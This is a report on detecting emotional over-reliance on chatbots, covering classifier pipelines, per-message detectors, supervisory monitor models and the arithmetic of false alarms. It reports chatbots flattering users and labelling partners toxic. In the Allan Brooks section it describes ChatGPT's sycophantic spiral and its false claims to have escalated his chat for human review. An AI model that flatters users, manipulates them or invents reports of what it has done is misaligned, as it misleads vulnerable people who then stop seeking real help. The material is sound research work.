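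The behaviours appeared in 9.8% of user messages overall, but they were very unevenly spread. Among the 72 conversations with any of them, the median had only four such messages. Five conversations contained 61% of all such messages, and one of those had 294.

### Why harm has its own list

Nguyen and colleagues count a bad outcome as harm only if the chatbot, or the user's relationship with it, causes the outcome or makes it worse. By this definition, the man's anguish when Replika seemed not to be listening is a harm, but his discovery of his wife's affair is not. If a user mentions a depression that began years earlier, annotators treat it as background.

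Keeping the lists separate lets researchers investigate whether reliance leads to harm. If the definition of over-reliance included harm, as OpenAI's does, every over-reliant person would be harmed by definition. A combined list would also label people as damaged for behaviour that may be helping them. Most of the 72 conversations with any of the behaviours showed no harm.

The separation is incomplete, however, because the list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", which together account for 24 of the 117 instances of harm. When a message that shows emotional dependence also counts as the harm of dependency, the behaviour and the harm occur together partly by definition. This weakens the finding that certain behaviours tend to accompany harm.

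Some of the other harms are mild or arguably good for the person. One user said that talking to the chatbot had made them realise how lonely they were, which is painful but could lead them to do something about it. Another became distressed when her chatbot gave the standard advice to see a therapist, because she could not afford one. The 10.5% of conversations with observable harm therefore includes some minor upsets, but it excludes any harm that users never mentioned.

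### Withdrawal from other people is the hardest sign to see

Withdrawal is often the first sign a parent or friend notices, but it hardly appears in the transcripts. Only five messages had users saying they needed other people less, and only one showed someone returning compulsively after trying to stop. Isolation was on the list of harms, but annotators confirmed no cases of it. The only confirmed harm to someone's wider social life was one divorce.

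These numbers are not evidence that withdrawal is rare. People who stop seeing their friends seldom tell a chatbot, and they may not think of a quiet month as withdrawal until much later. Among the 63 participants whose files had usable dates, the median history covered two sessions over about two and a half hours, so most of those files were too short to show a habit of trying to quit and coming back. Human annotators also struggled to identify compulsive return. Before discussion, their agreement on it was 0.53, compared with a median of 0.73 for the 14 behaviours, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

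Anthropic's ratings have the same limitation because each is based on a single conversation. The language model can infer a longer pattern only if the user describes one, for example by writing "I keep coming back". The most useful remarks compare the present with the past. In one illustration, a parent says that they and their partner used to work out family conflicts together but that the AI's advice is now more helpful. A reviewer would otherwise need months of chats to find that change.

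In conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as moderate or severe for reliance, roughly a quarter of users seemed to have no working support from other people, because it was absent, estranged or rejected. Most had some support, but with gaps, and a few had plenty. Even strong reliance on a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that someone is isolated.

The student who stopped answering friends in September would be easy to miss under any of these definitions. If the student spends four hours a night discussing films and coursework, the messages may contain none of the 14 behaviours. OpenAI's definition fits best because the friendships have suffered, but applying it requires knowing about them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that patterns of use over time and users' own reports may capture compulsive use and the displacement of other people better than transcripts do.

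### What questionnaires find

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask users about things they do not mention in a chat. The AI Attachment Scale has 15 items and separately measures emotional closeness, moral regard for the AI, and social substitution (using AI in place of human contact). Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed it in five studies with 1,259 people, according to the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*. A person could score high on closeness but low on substitution, which a single dependence score would not show.

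But people who say they feel dependent on chatbots do not always agree with the statements on dependence scales. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 of them agreed that they felt dependent. Those 74 scored higher than the others on several items from existing dependence scales, but still mostly disagreed with them. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 on a five-point scale, the strongest disagreement. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4.

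Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales do not match young people's experience of dependence. But these participants may have been describing a different kind of dependence. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. Most wrote about schoolwork, coding, planning and decisions, and many worried about losing skills. They may have been right to say both that they depended on AI and that the dependence was not emotional. The boundary is not sharp, though. One participant felt they had to talk to a chatbot before making a decision and also to feel better when anxious.

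The study's dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, but the length of their sessions did not differ significantly. Frequency may therefore be a better sign of dependence than session length. A person who opens the app for two minutes whenever they feel uneasy may be more dependent than one who talks for two hours on Sunday, but a rule based only on session length would flag the second person and miss the first. The participants mostly used chatbots as tools, so it is unclear whether the same applies to companion chatbots.

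### Is it attachment, addiction or something else?

Researchers disagree about whether to call emotional over-reliance on chatbots an addiction. In psychology, a behavioural addiction usually has six components: the activity dominates the person's life, changes their mood, takes growing amounts of time to have the same effect, causes distress when they stop, conflicts with other parts of life, and draws them back after they quit. "Withdrawal" here means the distress of stopping, as it does with drugs, rather than avoiding other people.

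The main evidence for addiction comes from users' own accounts. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports that Drexel University researchers found all six components in 318 posts about teenagers' chatbot use. Many of the teenagers described use that began as helpful or harmless but later became hard to give up, even when they wanted to. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a similar study of 334 Reddit posts, which also used the six components and found three patterns of use. First author Karen Shen and her colleagues argue that chatbots are compelling partly because they can grant almost any request instantly and with little effort.

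In a larger Drexel study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) searched 895,600 Reddit posts and analysed quotations from 3,930 that seemed to concern teenagers. People described finding comfort, exploring their identity and practising for real relationships, but also becoming dependent, using the chatbot in place of other people and having trouble at school. Those who knew the chatbot was artificial could still feel guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards it.

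These studies show that some young people have experiences that closely resemble addiction, but they cannot show how many, because the researchers looked for posts about the problem. Namvarpour and colleagues' search, for example, gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress, or overuse with recovery. A language model inferred the writers' ages from the text. All six components appeared across the 318 posts, but each teenager did not necessarily have all six.

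Some clinicians also describe heavy chatbot use in terms of addiction. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating intensive use as a possible behavioural addiction that can interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis. This is a hypothesis to test, since the paper is a viewpoint article that draws on early clinical observations. The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes research in which users felt "incomplete" without access to AI, which some researchers interpret as a sign of a deeper emotional bond.

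The opposing worry is that a checklist designed for drugs and gambling could classify ordinary behaviour as a disorder. Someone in love also thinks about one person constantly, feels better around them, and is miserable when they leave. Milton and colleagues cite this danger, and their participants' accounts give it some support, since many who called themselves dependent were describing a convenient tool that they used too readily. The trials also suggest that typical users don't become dependent, since few of the people given Replika kept using it afterwards.

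The term "attachment" is disputed too. Some researchers call the bond parasocial, a term for one-sided closeness to a figure such as a television presenter who does not know the viewer exists. Others reply that a chatbot, unlike a presenter, can answer, remember last week's conversation and change the subject. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a middle position, in which the relationship is a distinct kind that feels mutual to the user whether or not the AI feels anything. That is enough to justify calling the user's side of the bond "attachment".

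It is less clear that the bond is a disorder. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes the term "attachment dysregulation" for people who repeatedly fail to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes, to the point of lasting distress or disruption of daily life. The editorial presents this as a distinction to test, not an established syndrome. The choice of word matters in practice because someone who thinks of a user as addicted will probably try to reduce their use, while someone who thinks of the same user as attached will worry about how taking the chatbot away will affect them.

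### Hard examples

Under Anthropic's criteria, a message such as "Thank you, talking about this made me feel so much better" counts as ordinary gratitude, not attachment or reliance. The taxonomy excludes casual politeness, but its definition of emotional dependence includes acknowledging that the chatbot has brought relief. Nguyen and colleagues quote almost exactly this message as an illustration of dependency. The user who wrote it had returned many times with her family problems and had told the chatbot that she would always love it, so the researchers had other reasons for concern. A classifier that saw only the thanks would have no reason for concern, since most people would say the same to a helpful pharmacist.

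Over-reliance is harder to detect in role-play. A user who tells a fictional prince that she cannot live without him may be writing dialogue. Even after transcripts of pure role-play are set aside, a remaining conversation can mix a story with real feelings. One such conversation in Nguyen and colleagues' data centred on a fictional break-up, with the chatbot playing an ex-partner, and it is among the 12 with observable harm. It is difficult to judge from the text whether the jealousy was the user's or the character's.

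Users' behaviour outside the story is more informative. Under Anthropic's criteria, attachment is severe when someone keeps elaborate files to preserve a chatbot's personality between sessions and is distraught when a session resets. In one group of severe cases that Sharma and colleagues summarised, more than half of the users said the relationship was real, not role-play. If a writer closes the story and asks for help with chapter four, that is good evidence against such attachment.

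A woman who cannot leave the house because of a physical disability and chats with an AI every morning would show several of the signs. If she says the conversations make her less lonely because few people visit, the taxonomy classes that as filling a gap in human company. Anthropic's criteria might rate her as vulnerable, since being isolated and being housebound both raise the rating, although a stable, well-managed condition lowers it. Neither classification means she is over-reliant. The study *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who use AI a similar amount can do so for casual enjoyment, for some extra reassurance, or as a central way of managing their emotions.

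OpenAI's question about what the chatbot has displaced works well in her case. There is little reason to worry if she still looks forward to her niece's visits and would only be annoyed by a week-long outage, but more reason if she has started asking her niece not to come. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that labels of over-reliance may most burden people who have few other sources of company.

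The last case is a man who tells a chatbot that he has stopped speaking to his father, who used to hit him. He may be talking to the chatbot more as a result. A classifier that looked for lost relationships would flag this as withdrawal, although the estrangement may be a healthy decision. The taxonomy handles this case fairly well because it counts a lost relationship as harm only if the chatbot contributed to it. Under Anthropic's criteria, he would be severely vulnerable if the physical abuse were continuing, which would be a reason for care but not evidence of dependence on the chatbot.

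The case changes if the word "abusive" came from the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which the AI confidently labelled partners as toxic or narcissistic and told users to block them, after hearing only one side. Some users decided to end relationships based directly on those verdicts. The taxonomy lists this kind of deference as giving up judgement, and here the chatbot could have caused a loss of contact. But people who grew up with abuse often need to ask someone whether what happened to them was normal, so the question alone is not a sign of over-reliance. A reviewer would have to read back to see whether the man described what his father did and reached his own conclusion, or whether the chatbot applied the label after he described a quarrel.

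## How software detects these signs in conversations

A reviewer has to read the whole chat to find out who first used the word "abusive". Nobody can do that for millions of conversations, and most users would not want a stranger reading theirs, so researchers use language models instead. Sharma and colleagues ran the largest such study, on 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

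### Anthropic's pipeline

Analyzing every conversation closely with a large model would be expensive, so the pipeline starts with a small one, Claude Haiku 4.5. It filters out conversations with almost no bearing on the study, such as requests to fix code, and those in which the user has malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total.

Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then reads the remaining conversations. It applies the written criteria for attachment, reliance and vulnerability, and rates each conversation on four more scales: the user's treatment of the AI as an authority, and the chatbot's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions.

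Next, Opus writes a short structured description of the behaviour behind the ratings. Other software turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses these numbers to group the descriptions, and a language model writes a summary of each group. The summaries use illustrative phrases instead of direct quotations, so researchers can learn what people in a group tend to do without seeing anyone's chat.

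If the student who stopped answering friends spends the evening discussing films, Haiku will probably discard the conversation. If the student writes "you're the only one I can talk to", the conversation will probably go on to Opus and get a moderate rating for attachment. It then becomes one of the 4,150 conversations behind the attachment summaries, and no one at Anthropic learns who the student is. The pipeline can estimate how common a problem is, but it wasn't designed to help individual users.

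The groups provide information that a count would not. Users with moderate or severe attachment most often treated the AI as a substitute therapist, and treating it as a romantic partner was also common. In one group, people described the AI as their only or main emotional outlet, and some used it for up to eight hours a day. About half of that group called this a problem but continued. A chatbot would not have to raise the subject with those users, because they had already raised it.

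Grouping also exposed some of the classifier's mistakes. The authority scale was meant to detect users who submit to the AI, but one set of flagged conversations came from users who made the AI call them "Master".

### How far to trust the ratings

To check Opus, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare. Opus chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure, which Anthropic emphasises, is a lenient test because each scale has only four levels. A program that always answered "moderate" would be within one level of the human on every conversation except those the human rated "none". Exact agreement is more informative, and it was highest for authority, reliance and attachment. With only one human rater, though, nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with the first.

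Sharma and colleagues tested the Haiku screen separately by running 5,000 conversations through both models. Haiku discarded 78% of them, including about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The test used Opus's ratings as the standard, so it would not count a sign that both models overlooked as a miss.

Severe vulnerability appeared in roughly one conversation in 300, severe attachment in one in 1,200, and severe reliance in one in 2,500. Milder forms were more common. According to Anthropic, attachment and reliance were each moderate in about one conversation in 450 to 500, and mild in about one in 150.

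For a week's sample of 1.5 million conversations, these rates imply about 1,250 with severe attachment and 600 with severe reliance. These are counts of conversations, not people, so a user who declares their love for Claude every night could appear seven times if they start a new chat each time, but only once if they continue the same chat. The rate for severe attachment, about 0.08% of conversations, lies between OpenAI's estimates for weekly users and for messages. The two companies used different definitions and units, so this is only rough agreement that strong signs are rare on general assistants.

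Sharma and colleagues also applied the classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe signs, especially vulnerability, became more common over that year. The researchers could not tell whether users had grown more willing to confide in Claude or whether, as the model improved, fewer people sent feedback about basic failures, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

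### Fourteen detectors for single messages

Anthropic's classifiers rate a whole conversation once on each scale. Nguyen and colleagues instead built a yes-or-no detector for each of the 14 behaviours in their taxonomy, and each detector judges one user message at a time. They used three open-weight models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, and ran them on their own machines because the donated chats were too sensitive to send to an outside company.

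A detector receives the message along with up to five turns before it and five after. This context helps separate a confession from a line of dialogue. A live version would have less context, because the later turns would not exist yet when the chatbot replies.

In the zero-shot version of the test, the model received only instructions. In the few-shot version, it also saw seven labelled examples, all from other users so that it could not just learn one person's phrasing. The researchers tried two ways of choosing the examples. They also tried letting the models reason before answering and having the three models vote.

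They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 1 is perfect, and a detector that finds no real cases scores 0. The table shows the best score from any combination of model and prompt, and the number of conversations that contained the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Best F1 | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Says it fills a gap in human company | 1.00 | 4 |
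| Says it is better than, or unlike, any person | 0.96 | 5 |
| Fears losing it or seeing it change | 0.96 | 2 |
| Lets it decide what feelings mean or what to do | 0.93 | 13 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 0.91 | 22 |
| Changes mood in response to its replies | 0.91 | 9 |
| Makes it part of their identity | 0.91 | 3 |
| Shares private life | 0.85 | 35 |
| Relies on it for comfort or closeness | 0.78 | 16 |
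| Feels hurt or rejected by it | 0.78 | 6 |
| Is upset when it drops its expected role | 0.77 | 8 |
| Treats the chatbot as a genuine companion | 0.70 | 58 |
| Says they need other people less | 0.00 | 5 |
| Tries to stop and keeps returning | 0.00 | 1 |

Twelve of the 14 detectors met the researchers' standard for satisfactory detection, but the top of the ranking is misleading because the perfect score is based on only seven messages in four conversations, and the detector for fear of loss had chats from only two people. The detectors for trusting the chatbot's advice and letting it decide are probably more reliable, because they scored above 0.9 on a wider range of people.

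These scores are also the best of many attempts, chosen after seeing the results. Without reasoning, the average score across models and behaviours was 0.59 for zero-shot prompts and 0.64 for few-shot prompts with randomly chosen examples. The averages rise to 0.69 and 0.74 if the two behaviours that no detector found are left out. With Gemma, adding examples raised the score for identity from 0.61 to 0.83 but lowered the score for feeling hurt from 0.71 to 0.63, so a developer could not expect one prompt to work for everything.

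The test was also easier than real use because one message in five contained the behaviour, far more than in ordinary chats, so precision in practice would be lower. But the researchers made half of the negative examples difficult by choosing messages that showed another behaviour on the list.

Every detector missed every case of the two rarest behaviours, compulsive return and "needs other people less". On the researchers' second measure, which averages the scores for "yes" and "no", the best result was 0.444, the same as a program would get by always answering "no". This proves little about compulsive return, because there was only one case to find and so no real example from another user to show the model. The failure on "needs other people less" is more worrying, because five different people had said it in some form. These two behaviours are the taxonomy's closest matches to loss of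 control and social withdrawal, which the student's friends would most want someone to notice.

### Following a risk over time

If over-reliance shows in behaviours that recur and combine, detecting it requires combining flags from multiple exchanges. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time. It suggests studying users instead of individual messages.

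*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) simulated users with various vulnerabilities and aims, and scored the chatbots' replies turn by turn. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, and did so earlier and more sharply when the simulated user sought dependence on the chatbot or wanted their experiences glorified. Some conversations got worse gradually, others went wrong just after the first turn and stayed that way, and in a few types of case the chatbot recovered. A detector that reads only the opening would miss the gradual cases, while one that steps in at the first bad reply would interrupt some chats that were about to improve.

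OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes the company's system of "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry information about earlier signs of danger from one chat to the next. For example, a user might hint at suicide on Monday, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask an ordinary-looking question about medicines. Without the note, ChatGPT would have only the question. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT is supposed to use them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

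In internal tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, separate updates improved safe responses by 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so these improvements are hard to judge. If they are relative changes, a 50% improvement could mean going from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so they do not measure how often ChatGPT responds safely in ordinary use.

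OpenAI scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more, because a mistaken note can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later chats that raise no concerns. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preference for everyday replies with and without the notes.

Safety summaries would not help the student. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI mentions extending them to biology and cybersecurity, not emotional dependence. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time, which suits a crisis. But a system would have to keep notes for months to notice that someone who mentioned four friends in September mentions none in December, and those notes would have to include remarks that were harmless when the user made them.

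Some effects may appear only after a person stops using the chatbot, when a classifier that reads chats cannot detect them. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, found that nearly 44% of vulnerable users had lower and more volatile emotional states during and after use. The decline came earlier within a seven-day window among users with mainly anxiety or with several risks at once. The study concludes that existing safeguards seem insufficient to detect such delayed problems.

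### A second model that watches the chat

A developer can also have another model monitor the conversation as it happens. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested this approach using Claude Opus 4.1. After every message from either side, the monitoring model evaluates the whole conversation so far and classifies the relationship as parasocial or not. It does this five times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and the votes determine whether to block the conversation or rephrase the reply.

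The researchers had Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. Ten showed a parasocial relationship developing, ten had a sycophantic chatbot but no such relationship, and ten had neither. When blocking required all five votes, the supervisor blocked all ten parasocial conversations and none of the others. With a simple majority, it also blocked six of the sycophantic ones. When one vote was enough, it blocked nine of the sycophantic conversations and three of the ordinary ones.

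Requiring unanimity makes sense if, as the researchers assume, missing a sign does little harm because the supervisor will check again one message later. But the perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Claude wrote the conversations and a Claude model judged them, so both may have relied on the same idea of what attachment looks like. The supervisor usually needed only the first few messages, and in one case only the user's opening remark that the chatbot was the only source they trusted now. A writer with 20 messages to depict a parasocial relationship has to make it obvious quickly, while with real users it may take months to become obvious.

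Confusing emotional dependence with sycophancy is likely to matter in practice because the two often appear together but call for different responses. A developer can fix flattery by changing the chatbot, without suggesting to the user that anything is wrong with them. Cost is another obstacle because the method used about ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as a standard chatbot.

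*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIELD, a supervisory system that looks for bad behaviour by the chatbot instead of dependence in the user. Its instructions list five problems, including encouraging over-attachment, using guilt to prolong a chat, and reinforcing isolation. If a user says they would rather stay in than see friends and the chatbot replies that friends only let people down, SHIELD should show a warning.

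Five chatbots answered 100 synthetic prompts, and a psychotherapist on the research team judged 64 of the 498 exchanges inappropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of these, a recall of 59%. It also flagged 22 acceptable replies, so 63% of its flags were correct. The paper reports that SHIELD cut inappropriate content by 50–79%, depending on the chatbot. This counts every correctly flagged reply as removed, though users who see a warning have usually seen the reply too.

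SHIELD caught 59% of the bad replies when its instructions fully defined each problem, but only 30% when they just named the problems. Llama Guard 4, a model made specifically for safety classification, caught none, so a company's general safety filter may not cover emotional manipulation.

Every test exchange was a single prompt and reply, and only one person judged them. SHIELD might do better with a longer conversation history, or it might do worse, because a chatbot can encourage isolation through a series of replies that each look kind.

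### Signals beyond the text

A service can also measure when, how often and for how long people use it without reading their messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that signs of emotional dependence are associated with high levels of use. But the studies of Character.AI users and young adults showed that long hours alone are a poor indicator of dependence.

Changes in a person's own pattern would probably be more useful than a fixed limit. The student's move from half an hour in the afternoon to four hours a night is informative even if every message is about films, though it could have an innocent explanation, such as a new job with night shifts or a deadline. A chatbot could reasonably use such data to decide which users to gently ask about their week, since asking does little harm if the person has just been busy.

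In Sharma and colleagues' data, users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favorably than average, so a developer who waited for complaints would miss many over-reliant users.

### The Allan Brooks transcripts

In May 2025, conversations with ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). ChatGPT also told him that the fate of the world was in his hands and urged him to warn government agencies about security flaws. The episode lasted about three weeks and left an unusually complete record. It was a delusion rather than a case of slow dependence, but like dependence, it built up over many messages.

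Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission and published the results as *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). He used classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed and released that March. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (2025).

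Agreement alone would be weak evidence, since a chatbot should agree nearly every time with someone whose arithmetic is correct. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for telling a user that he is exceptional in nine messages out of ten. A system that counted such flags over a few days could have picked out this conversation without understanding the mathematics. Emotional over-reliance is harder to detect by counting flags because its signs are much sparser, even in the donated companion chats.

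Adler's flags show that the classifiers could recognise the problem, but he ran them months after the event, so the flags do not show that OpenAI received a warning at the time and ignored it. There is no evidence that OpenAI was using the classifiers on live conversations. It had described the joint research as a first step and had not committed to using them that way, and Futurism reported in 2025 that the company had not said it was doing so.

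The alarm that certainly reached OpenAI came from Brooks himself. Once he realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, and it replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When he asked for proof, it said his distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had manually triggered another. Hours later it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

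ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether the company's systems have flagged a chat. Futurism reports that even Adler, who spent four years at OpenAI, found ChatGPT's insistence disturbing. Such a false promise is dangerous because a distressed person who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. Adler recommends giving chatbots an accurate, current list of their features and testing whether they describe those features honestly.

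Brooks was also sceptical enough to write to OpenAI's support team, reporting severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. After an automated exchange, a reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and remembered about him. When he asked for his report to go to the safety or legal team, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He then sent more detail and files of excerpts, but got no sign that anyone with the power to act had read them. By March 2026, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), he was suing the company.

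## False alarms, missed cases and privacy

Allan Brooks reported his own case to OpenAI but got no sign that anyone with the power to act had read his report. Most over-reliant users will never report anything, so a company that wants to find them has to search everyone's conversations. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If 0.15% of them show signs of heightened attachment, as the company estimated in October 2025, the search has to pick out about 1.35 million people from among nearly 899 million who show none.

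The February 2026 update included no new estimate of attachment. The closest later figures are Anthropic's from December 2025, which count conversations instead of people. OpenAI warned that its October estimates might change substantially as its definitions and methods improved.

### How a rare sign produces false alarms

In a footnote to those estimates, OpenAI wrote, "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." The number of false positives depends on error rates that the company did not give, so this example uses assumed rates.

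Among one million users, 1,500 show the sign if the base rate is 0.15%. A detector with 90% recall would find 1,350 of them and miss 150. Its precision would then depend on how often it wrongly flags the other 998,500 users.

| Unaffected users wrongly flagged (assumed) | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% |

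Even if a detector correctly clears 99% of unaffected users, about seven in eight of its flags would be false alarms about people such as a nurse who chats after a late shift. For 90% of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 6,700 unaffected users.

Repeated checks increase the number of people who are falsely flagged. If the detector runs every week and its mistakes are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a week means about 5% of unaffected users get at least one false flag in a year. At 1% a week, about 41% do. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because someone who writes effusively one week will probably do so the next. Fewer people would then get false flags, but those who did would get them repeatedly.

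The same arithmetic applies to the 0.15% estimate. If a detector with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% flagged 0.15% of users, two-thirds of the flags would be false and the real share would be about 0.06%. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but it acknowledged that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

False flags would probably fall mostly on the many people who discuss their personal lives with chatbots. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice and that nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. An employee leaked the figures, and "life advice" is evidently a broad category. Still, a detector that mistakes questions about a boyfriend for dependence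 on the chatbot could wrongly flag many conversations.

### Why a good test score can mislead

Nguyen and colleagues tested their 14 detectors on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. Bayes' rule converts a score from such a test into the precision to expect in ordinary use. If r is the recall, f is the share of negative messages wrongly flagged and π is the base rate, then precision P is:

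P = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The numerator is the share of all messages that are correctly flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged, correctly or not. Recall and the false-alarm rate are properties of the detector, so they should stay roughly the same when the mix of messages changes, but precision changes because it also depends on π.

One of the 14 behaviours is claiming that the chatbot is better than, or unlike, any person. Using instructions alone, the GLM model detected these claims with a precision of 90% and a recall of 75%. Putting P = 0.9, r = 0.75 and π = 0.2 into the formula gives a false-alarm rate of f = 2.1%. But Nguyen and colleagues found only 16 such claims in 12,726 user messages, a base rate of 0.126%. Across all those messages, the detector would find 12 of the 16 claims and raise about 265 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 90% to about 4%.

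Half of the negative messages in the test were deliberately difficult, which makes this estimate too pessimistic. If the detector made mistakes only on difficult messages, its precision in these chats would be about 19%. However, the chats came from users of companion chatbots, and such claims are probably rarer on a general assistant.

The bigger problem is that the test was too small to measure the false-alarm rate, f. The published scores match a test of 12 real claims and 48 other messages, with one false alarm. With one error in 48, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%, and precision in ordinary use could be anywhere from under 1% to over 60%. The best detector for this behaviour, which used Gemma, had 100% precision, but this only means it raised no false alarms on a similarly small set of messages. For half of its flags to be right in ordinary use, a detector with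 75% recall could wrongly flag only about one message in 1,060. Showing that it met this standard would take around 3,000 negative messages without a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues caution against reading their scores as estimates of precision in real use.

### When a flag justifies a response

A developer who has a flag must decide whether it is strong enough to act on. Let p be the probability that the sign is real, B the benefit of intervening when it is, and C the cost of intervening when it is not. Compared with doing nothing, acting has an expected value of:

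pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that asking the student about their week does 10 units of good if they really are withdrawing from friends, and that the same question does 1 unit of harm by annoying the nurse. Asking then does more good than harm on average if the chance of a real case is above 1/11, or about 9%, so a flag with a precision of 12% would justify it. Telling a parent might do 50 units of good in a real case and 100 units of harm in a false one, for example by revealing that a teenager is gay. That raises the threshold to 67%, and a flag with a precision of 57% would not meet it. These values are invented, and people will disagree about them, partly because they disagree about the moral weight of false alarms. But on almost any values, weak evidence justifies only responses that do little harm if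 the flag is wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues reach the same conclusion without the formula. They argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a high-stakes response. They also want users and relevant experts to help set the thresholds, since B and C can't be inferred from a detector's accuracy.

B has to account for the chance that the response works. If the question about the student's week helps only one over-reliant user in ten, B falls from 10 to 1 and the threshold rises from 9% to 50%. A developer therefore can't say how accurate its detector needs to be without knowing how its messages affect people. The harm from a false alarm can also grow, because a fifth unnecessary question will annoy the nurse more than the first did.

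A mild response also lets the user answer, which provides more evidence. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, a flag is 90 times as likely for an affected user as for an unaffected one. One flag raises the probability from 0.15% to 12%, and a second, independent flag would raise it to 92%. This is the best mathematical argument for looking at patterns instead of single messages. However, if a novelist triggers both flags by writing the same lovesick character, the flags are not independent, and the second adds almost nothing. A direct answer from the user, such as "I've been on nights all month", is probably stronger evidence than another flag from the same classifier.

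### When experts disagree

More data and better models would reduce some of these errors, but only as far as people agree on the right answer. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 of its models' replies in serious mental health situations. It reports that the clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which it calls fair reliability. This agreement may be weaker than it seems, because two clinicians approving replies at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved half of them, and 68% of the time if each approved 80%.

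The clinicians were judging replies, not deciding which users were over-reliant, so their disagreement is not an error rate for detection. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a much higher score, with language models grading 97.6% of the updated model's replies on emotional reliance as acceptable under company policy. This score measures compliance with that written policy on a set of hard cases, so it is not a detection error rate either. If clinicians disagree about a quarter of replies, some of them would probably object to replies that the policy allows.

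The best evidence on the signs themselves comes from the five annotators who labelled the donated companion chats. Nguyen and colleagues report that, before discussion, the annotators gave the same label in 92.5% of decisions about whether a user was sharing their private life. Agreement fell to 67% for claims that the chatbot was better than any person, and to 58.5% for users saying they needed other people less. The annotators agreed least on some of the signs closest to withdrawal. Their majority vote served as the correct answer for the detectors, so an answer marked wrong may sometimes have matched the label chosen by a reasonable minority.

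Human review is less effective at preventing false alarms when signs of emotional reliance are rare. OpenAI estimates that they appear in 0.03% of messages. At that rate, a careful reader who wrongly flagged one ordinary message in a thousand would produce about three false alarms for every real sign. People are more useful for checking messages that software has already selected, because real signs are more common among them.

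### Who gets the errors

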